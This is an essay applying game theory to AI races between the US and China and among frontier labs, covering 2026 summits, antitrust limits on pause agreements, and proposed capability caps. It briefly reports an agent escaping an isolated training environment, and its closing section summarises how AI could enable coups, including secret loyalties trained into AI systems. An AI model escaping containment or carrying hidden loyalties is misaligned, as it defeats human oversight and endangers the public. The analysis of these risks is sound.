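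| Players | Risk of catastrophe if α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both with π = 0.1 | 7% | 42% |
| Two, with π = 0.1 and π = 0.5 | 23% | 75% |
| Ten, all with π = 0.1 | 3% | 21% |

In the second row, persuading the more cautious player to care even more about safety would not change the result, because the other player's π determines it.

Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any such risk. He later agreed to go ahead as long as the chance was no more than about three in a million. Compton evidently considered a Nazi victory far less bad than the end of humanity, but he accepted some risk of ending humanity to prevent a Nazi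 victory.

The table also shows that ten players are safer than two. With more rivals, a little extra power is less likely to beat all of them, so each player gains less from taking risks. Roussel and colleagues expect the opposite in a race where only the first system counts. In Polborn's model, a single developer would have no reason to take any risk, so the danger of an accident would be lowest. But the danger of lock-in would be highest, because no rival could stop the developer from entrenching itself.

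### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Much of this work started from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the AI race, circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. They also asked whether it would help if teams knew each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a leader 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster, while one a full point ahead can be completely safe.

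Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these average risks:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands hesitates to give up safety for a lead it may not need. Once both teams know they are close, each cuts safety to get ahead.

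In the original model, the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck and find that openness about capabilities can then make a race safer. Learning each other's capabilities makes two states less careful if they are close, but more careful if they are far apart. The loss of care among close rivals matters more when a small lead almost guarantees victory, which makes public information more dangerous than private information, but the added care among distant rivals outweighs it if luck matters enough.

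Their historical cases include examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force came to believe the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build long-range missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have slowed the race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the space race by showing the United States that the rivals were closer than it had thought. The American programme, which had been in no hurry, put up its own satellite four months later.

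Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. They count this in favour of secrecy because they are measuring the danger of accidents. In a contest over permanent control, the same secrecy would hide a bid from rivals until it was too late to stop it.

### How a small chance of greed spreads

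Rivals can be mistaken about each other's motives as well as their capabilities. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish mistrust (uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do) from misperception (imperfect observation of its actions) and misunderstanding (uncertainty about its beliefs). Mistrust alone can cause conflict between two states that would both have preferred peace.

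Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, explain how this can happen. In their model, two states decide whether to arm, and each knows its own preferences but not the other's. Nearly all possible states would hold back if they were sure that the rival would too, but a few are greedy and arm whatever happens. Applied to bids for control, the argument goes like this:

1. Greedy states seek control.
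2. Some other states are almost greedy. The small chance of facing a greedy rival is enough to make them seek control as well.
3. A rival is now more likely to seek control than the number of greedy states would suggest, so states that are slightly more trusting also do so.
4. Each new group raises the probability further, until even the most peaceful states seek control.

Whether the process continues until every state seeks control depends on how many states each step adds. Suppose that 2% of possible states are greedy, and that each percentage point of risk that the rival will bid causes another 1.5% of states to bid. The share seeking control then rises from 2% to 5%, 10%, 16%, 26%, 42%, 64%, 99% and 100%. If each point of risk adds only 0.8%, the share stops rising at 10%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when this effect is strong enough, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however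 rare greedy states are.

The more a player fears a rival's rule, the stronger the multiplier becomes. In the earlier stag hunt, a player with an L of 1 would bid only if the chance of a rival bid were above 74%, while for a player with an L of 9 the threshold was 21%.

The argument assumes that preferences vary continuously, with some states just short of greedy. Baliga and Sjöström contrast it with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, in which states want either war or security. In that model, if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Fear also spreads only if every state expects the others to follow the same chain of reasoning, which real governments may not do.

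Talking can stop the spread, even though Aumann argued that promises of restraint carry no information. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with three types of state. A very tough state always arms, and a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will. Both mainly want the rival to hold back, so both send a conciliatory message. A fairly tough state cares most about making the same choice as its rival. It therefore announces that it is a hawk, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes doubt about what the rival will do. Because fairly tough states identify themselves this way, a conciliatory message must come from a normal state or one of the rare very tough ones. If very tough states are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

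Baliga and Sjöström warn that talk doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, and that a large advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Moving first would bring an enormous advantage if it secured permanent control. Talk is therefore more promising while no single step can secure such control.

### When the remedy does not fit the game

A player that misjudges its rival may choose a remedy meant for another game. The payoffs below come from the earlier examples of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken.

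| Measure | Game actually played | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of restraint | Prisoner's dilemma | The rival bids unopposed and gets 0.5 instead of −0.9, while the player that keeps its promise gets −1.4 |
| Promise of restraint | Chicken | The rival bids unopposed and gets 0.5, while the player that keeps its promise gets −1.4 |
| Irrevocable threat to seek control | Stag hunt | A frightened rival that would have held back bids too, and both get −2.25 instead of 0 |
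| Irrevocable threat to seek control | Prisoner's dilemma | The rival bids, as it would have done anyway, and neither side can agree to enforced restraint |
| Penalties that only the rival can impose | Stag hunt | Neither player was greedy, and their fear remains, so both may still bid |

Penalties can also worsen mistrust where mistrust was the original problem. A player that builds the forces needed to punish a bid may look as if it is preparing its own. A player also has less to gain from holding back if it expects its rival to punish it on false evidence.

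Britain made Germany much the same offer twice, with different results. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building warships. Germany responded aggressively, and an arms race followed. In 1935 Germany accepted a treaty that limited its fleet to 35% the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's strategy insincere because he signed treaties he did not intend to respect. The apparent success of 1935 was more dangerous than the failure of 1912 because it reassured Britain about a greedy rival.

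A player that doesn't know its rival's motives has to weigh the risk of trusting a greedy rival against the risk of fighting a frightened one. Suppose the player isn't greedy itself, and a frightened rival will hold back if reassured and bid if not. If the player offers reassurance and then holds back, it gets 0 against a frightened rival and S against a greedy one. If it bids, it ends up in a contest with either kind and gets P. With the stag hunt payoffs, reassurance is better unless the player is more than 87% sure that its rival is greedy. If L is 9, that threshold falls to 58%. Even a player with strong suspicions can therefore reasonably try reassurance first, provided that a frightened rival would believe it.

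### Measures that help in all three games

Verification carries a risk for a player that can't tell which game it is in. It makes reassurance believable in a stag hunt and exposes cheats to penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken, detecting a bid can help the bidder, because a commitment works only if the rival sees it in time. In the earlier example, where neither player could see the other's choice, someone gained permanent control in 44% of cases. If one player can move first and inspectors report the move, the other gives way, and the first player gains permanent control 95% of the time.

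Faster detection can also undermine trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that it tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If it takes a firm more than about 2.3 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately. With somewhat faster detection, that equilibrium disappears and the race always ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile for a firm only when detection takes less than about 0.6 periods.

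What inspectors reveal also matters. Evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement is reassuring, but news that the rival is close behind could set off the race to cut safety that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. A neutral data centre that reports only whether computations followed the rules would avoid much of this danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists further risks of cooperating on safety, including exposing sensitive information about strategic technology and advancing the rival's AI more than one's own.

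Verification helps in all three games if others can use the information to stop a bid. Suppose they stop half of all lone bids before any harm is done, which restores mutual restraint. Holding back is then much less dangerous, so fear disappears from both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If a bidder that others stop also loses more than 0.5, greed disappears from the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and all three games become harmony. If L is 9, others have to stop more than half of lone bids to remove fear from the prisoner's dilemma.

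This calculation assumes that stopping a bid is safe. But sabotage by a lagging state could start a war, and a state strong enough to stop any rival's bid might be strong enough to make its own. Enforcement by several states together would be less threatening than enforcement by one, as long as none of them could use the shared forces alone.

Sharing the benefits securely also helps in all three games, without depending on catching anyone. If it cuts W and L from 1 to 0.4, all three examples become harmony. Some fear remained in the earlier calculation of sharing only because of the assumption that a second bid adds no danger. Sharing also slows the spread of fear, because a state that would lose less under its rival needs less confidence in that rival before holding back. But sharing may not satisfy a ruler who wants supremacy for its own sake, so the others still need to be able to stop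 a bid.

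## Which game rival states are in

Most writers on an AI race have the United States and China in mind. Which game the two are in depends on whether each government would seek permanent control if it were sure the other would hold back (greed), and whether it would if it were sure the other would seek it too (fear). Neither government has said publicly what it would do. Their leaders talk mainly about leading in AI, which doesn't settle the question because it could mean anything from selling the most software to ruling the world.

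### What each government wants to win

American leaders speak openly about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In its AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration called for unchallenged global dominance in technology. But most of the plan's measures were about building data centres and power supplies, spreading the use of AI and exporting American systems, which a country would also do if it only wanted to lead an industry.

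Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", which adds to the confusion because an American official who uses that phrase may be talking about ordinary chatbots. When the two governments announced a new dialogue in September 2026, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

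Chinese strategy puts more weight on adopting AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for new smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither document makes superintelligence a goal. Spreading ordinary AI could still help the Communist Party entrench itself at home, but that contest is between a government and its citizens, so a foreign rival's restraint would do little to change it.

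### Whether China is racing

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach it first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, who concludes that people associated with the United States built up almost all of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of these people probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge and stand to gain from competitive policies.

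The evidence against this view comes mostly from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI as a step towards the company's ultimate goal of artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek has long said its aim is AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The Chinese government may not share these companies' goals, but it could take over a project that seemed likely to succeed.

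A state's public silence is weak evidence that it has no secret programme, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Complete secrecy is harder today because satellite images can show a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but they can't show what is being trained there.

Rendall and colleagues add that Washington hasn't raced consistently either, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. This is good evidence against greed, because a government seeking permanent control would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the equipment for a competing bid, unless it had failed to see what the equipment could do.

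This point has lost some force since it was made. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in mid-November, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence, but Chinese buyers have ordered few while the country builds up its own chip industry. If Beijing wanted only to spread ordinary AI quickly, it would have reason to buy more. It may be protecting its chipmakers. It may also mind depending on a rival more than it minds the delay, which would be a sign of fear.

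### What each fears

The American government describes its lead as a form of protection. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping it "of utmost importance", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should face up to its gaps in AI and become self-reliant in chips and basic software. Both governments treat falling behind as a danger. Neither has publicly said it expects the other to use AI to rule it permanently, so these statements are better evidence of worry about ordinary military and economic weakness than of a very high L.

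The United States and China differ more over loss of control. According to the Chinese account described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump in September that AI should remain under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. A Chinese safety framework published in 2025 also lists loss of control among the risks of AI. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, and they cite a September 2026 *New York Times* story on Trump's view that a smart president is enough to control AI.

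In the model of a bid for control, a leader who underestimates the danger is more likely to be greedy. If he put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, he would make an uncontested bid as long as a catastrophe was less than 49 times as bad as winning was good. If he put it at 20%, he would refuse once a catastrophe was more than four times as bad. Underestimating the danger also undermines part of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States spends some of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that he assumed the American government would consider safety an important goal.

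### What the talks have produced

The two governments talked about AI at three summits in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, they held what Roytburg (2026) described in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* as their first AI dialogue. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

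Before the third summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, says Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November followed the same pattern. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The official Chinese account reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved,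 according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch no major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

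These measures would be useful in any of the three games. A channel for incidents could stop a false alarm from looking like an attack, which matters most in a stag hunt. Human control of major operations makes an accidental war less likely. Neither would stop a bid for permanent control. A dictator who personally commanded an army of machines would still meet the requirement for human control.

The agreements are also weak evidence of motives, because neither side gave up any means of winning. A greedy government would be as willing to install a hotline as a frightened one. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after opening their hotline in 1963.

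Exchanging safety methods may be more promising, because the leader can do it without giving up its lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that states have reason to share what they learn about alignment, because no state gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence. They also argue that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race. A drawback for preventing lock-in is that safer AI also makes a bid for control less risky.

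### How far apart they are

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in the hardware used to train and run them. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the group's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, though he was defending export restrictions when he said so.

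A seven-month lead may or may not be long enough to allow a pause for safety, since Aschenbrenner thought two years would be enough and two months would not. If AI systems took over AI research, the hardware gap might widen the lead, because the side with more chips could run more of these systems. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to narrow it in the long run by letting other countries build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They also warn that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because a large share of the world's advanced chips is made there.

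The earlier stag hunt, with catastrophe risks of 20% and 25%, can illustrate how a gap in strength affects each side's fear of the other. Suppose the stronger side would win a contest 80% of the time, and an uncontested bid would work as well as before for either side. The table shows how confident each side would need to be that the other will hold back before it would hold back too.

| | L = 1 | L = 9 |
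|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 26% | 79% |
| Stronger side | 44% | 86% |
| Weaker side | 0% | 60% |

The stronger side needs more reassurance because holding back means giving up a contest it would probably win. If L is 1, the weaker side does slightly better by standing aside, even when it is sure the other will bid (a payoff of −2.6 rather than −2.7). If the weaker side greatly fears being ruled by the other, it will bid despite the odds or turn to sabotage, as supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction expect.

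In a race, a country that is behind has more reason to speed up, because it will probably lose if it goes slowly, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. China could therefore be trying hard to catch up now and still be unwilling to contest an American bid if it fails to catch up.

The gap also makes it hard to interpret what the two presidents say about regulation. Limits on the most advanced AI would hold back the leader more than the laggard, so Xi would have reason to ask for them whether or not he would make a bid of his own from a stronger position. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead. Trump's refusal is also ambiguous, since his motive could be greed or doubt that China would keep to the rules.

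### The American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States has previously held a large lead over a rival in a technology that looked decisive. It had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During that period it left the Soviet government in place, and it tried and failed to negotiate a system of international control.

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy their bombs and then discuss inspection.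 The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

A prisoner's dilemma would explain this failure well, because each side was asking the other to hold back alone for a while. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch seriously attempted to solve the enforcement problem by proposing punishments that no country could veto, but the United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, so Moscow saw this as enforcement by its rival.

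A stag hunt would explain the same quarrel as a failure of trust between two governments that would both have preferred a world without the bomb. The timing counts against this, though not decisively. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and Soviet spies were already sending him American designs. He may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did. But he had also just seen them destroy two cities with it, and fear alone could also explain his decision.

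Chicken is a worse explanation, because it predicts that the weaker side will give way. In June 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs and the Soviet Union had none, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through on the ground, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The crisis resembled chicken, since each side left the other to decide whether to start a war, but the Soviet decision to build a bomb did not.

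The United States made no bid for permanent control while it was the only state that could, even though no treaty bound it and the Soviet Union couldn't bomb American cities in return. In a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, it should have made one. T was therefore probably below R, as in a stag hunt or harmony, partly because the United States lacked the means to make control last. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946, and its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to under two million in 1947. Bombs could have devastated the Soviet Union, but governing it would have required an occupying army that American voters didn't want to provide.

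AI could remove this obstacle, because robotic soldiers and automated officials might occupy a country without conscripts. An AI lead could also compound, whereas the bomb did little to help the Americans stay ahead, and their monopoly lasted only four years. Control would also be harder to negotiate, because private companies build today's most advanced AI and sell it to the public, whereas in 1946 governments ran the bomb programmes and uranium had few civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

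Two other differences favour restraint. China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union couldn't do before 1949, so a bid for dominance over it would be far more dangerous unless AI could disarm it first. Both sides also have reason to fear the technology itself, because AI, unlike a stored bomb, might escape and turn on its owner.

### Which game the evidence favours

The two governments would have said and done most of the same things whether they were greedy or only afraid. Either way, they would spend heavily on AI, guard their best chips and promise to keep humans in charge. The evidence for fear is therefore much better than the evidence for or against greed.

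The evidence weakly favours a stag hunt where permanent control is at stake. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said it aims to rule the other, the United States has sold China advanced chips, and it did not try to seize permanent control when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But leaders who planned to seize control would hide it, the chip sales may have been a misjudgement, and a single precedent from the 1940s is weak evidence of what other leaders would do with better tools. Chicken has the least support. Neither government behaves as if it would accept the other's dominance to avoid a clash, and China is building its own chips at considerable cost to avoid depending on American ones.

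The contest for leadership in AI looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least from Washington. Trump rejected new restrictions, citing the American lead, while Xi was asking for cooperation. If the United States wants to stay ahead whatever China does, and China would slow down only if the United States did, both will race. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could produce this result even if China isn't racing now.

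The game could also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. A government that doesn't believe permanent control is possible has never had to decide whether to seek it. Its present conduct is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if its scientists said success was a few months away.

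An offer to cap the largest training runs in both countries, with inspectors in each other's data centres, would test the governments' motives better than any of the statements so far. A frightened government would have reason to negotiate, while a greedy one would refuse or try to hide a project from the inspectors. A refusal wouldn't be conclusive, because a frightened government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects the unfinished business to be tariffs.

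## Which game rival firms and factions are in

AI companies, unlike states, have a government above them that can make them keep an agreement. The United States could limit by law how quickly American companies improve their models, and fine or close any that broke the limit. That would deal with a prisoner's dilemma between the companies even if they didn't trust each other. But the law wouldn't bind companies in China, and Trump has rejected calls for such regulation.

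Companies also deal with each other far more often than superpowers negotiate. They release several models a year, sell to the same customers and hire each other's staff. A company that cheats on a shared standard can therefore expect its rivals to drop the standard too, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But this works only for conduct that rivals can see. A company could use an unreleased model to build a better one, and its competitors might find out only when they were too far behind to respond.

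Most of this competition is for profit. A company that dominates its market still has to pay taxes and obey the courts, so market leadership isn't lock-in. The company's leaders would be bidding for permanent control only if they used their AI to escape the government's authority or to take over the government. The commercial race still affects who could make such a bid and how far ahead of everyone else they would be.

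### Competition law and agreements to pause

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why the company's lawyers might object. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they condemn agreements to limit output whatever the reasons, and they might treat a joint pause as such an agreement. Even a court that did consider the reasons might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

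The legal risk is greatest for the agreements most likely to work. A company that pauses on its own has agreed to nothing, so it runs little legal risk, but it has no assurance that others will follow. Commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would all provide that assurance, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and order pauses. That would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

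Companies can face legal risk just for talking about restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to coordinate on slowing AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, subscribers had sued all four companies and cited the exchange as evidence of an illegal deal, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Such statements are the easiest way to build trust in a stag hunt, and companies will make fewer of them if they lead to lawsuits.

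In his essay Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law lets companies coordinate more than the debate suggests. The government has been suspicious of the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they had asked for a broad exemption. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to limit each other's output could use that permission to keep out newcomers. A statute that made every developer stop at the same thresholds would be safer than an exemption. Felstead notes that it would also remove most of the legal problem, because companies don't conspire by obeying the law.

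### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a lab should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

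They favour perplexity as a measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the uncertainty about the next word is roughly that of a choice between ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's results in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay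 within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expects the limit to push labs to do this.

If the labs are in a stag hunt, the lack of an inspector is a bigger problem than the lack of a penalty, because each lab lacks confidence in the others. Suppose four labs agree to a limit and any one of them can ruin the result by crossing it. If each is 90% reliable and decides independently, a lab can be only 73% sure that the other three will comply. In the stag hunt with catastrophe risks of 20% and 25%, the required confidence was 26% if L was 1 and 79% if L was 9, so 73% would be more than enough in the first case but too little in the second. To reach 79%, the other labs would each have to be about 92% reliable.

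A measure that labs can manipulate adds little to this confidence. If labs that cheat could always produce an acceptable score, checking scores would not lower the 79%. A lab that trusted the scores anyway could hold back while a rival made its bid.

Several measures together would be harder to game than one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. Tracking computing power would help with Kaplan's objection, because a lab that relied more on reinforcement learning would probably have to move computing power to it. Outsiders would need access to the company to check such figures. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent inspectors with much the same access as employees.

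OpenAI's decision to publish its scores was a modest costly signal. Pachocki admitted that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But a lab that meant to break the agreement could also have published its past scores, since they don't reveal what it is training now. Labs that learn they are close together may also become less careful, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

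Who benefits depends on the form of the limit. A cap on capability makes the leader wait while others catch up, so a decisive lead becomes less likely. A compulsory delay between models slows every company and leaves them in the same order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, wants a slowdown, is winning the race. Amodei has proposed a compulsory delay, while OpenAI, which Karpf considers behind, has proposed a cap. Self-interest would have given each of them reason to make the proposal it did, so the proposals are poor evidence of their motives.

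### Promises that depend on competitors

Some labs' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 had a similar provision. One reckless lab could therefore weaken the safeguards of all the others, much as the most reckless player determines the risk in Polborn's model. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic instead offered more restraint if others show restraint. A player in a stag hunt would want both kinds of rule, because it does best by matching the others.

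In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Nobody has tested the promise of June 2026, because the leading labs have never paused together in a way that others could verify. An open letter in 2023 asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic is talking about an option it doesn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. He may be right, since a lab gives up nothing by making a conditional promise while the condition seems unlikely to be met.

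However, both companies have since slowed down a little without waiting for others. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. It may have needed the time to fix the fault, so the pause doesn't show that it would hold back a system that worked. Anthropic's restraint is more informative. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too.

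Restraint can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If so, careless companies lose staff and sales, which reduces greed. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delays, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. American companies' restraint therefore depends on what China does as well as on what their American rivals do.

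On this evidence, the leading labs look more like players in a stag hunt than the American and Chinese governments do. The heads of four labs have supported a joint slowdown, and at least one company has accepted a delay before its rivals did. But a delay of six weeks is a small sacrifice, and it concerns the race to build better AI, so it reveals little about what a company's leaders would do if they had a real chance of permanent control. OpenAI writes in *Built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. That is weak evidence of its intentions, because a company planning to take control would write the same.

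### Coups without soldiers

Anyone who has tried to seize a state has needed other people's help. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB had recorded Gorbachev discussing plans to replace some of these officials, and the coup came a day before he was due to sign a treaty that would have weakened the central government. The KGB's own commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

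*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use AI to seize power without the help of people such as soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone involved in training an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would pass on to the systems it helped to build. The leaders of an AI project could keep its most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into military computers or develop new weapons.

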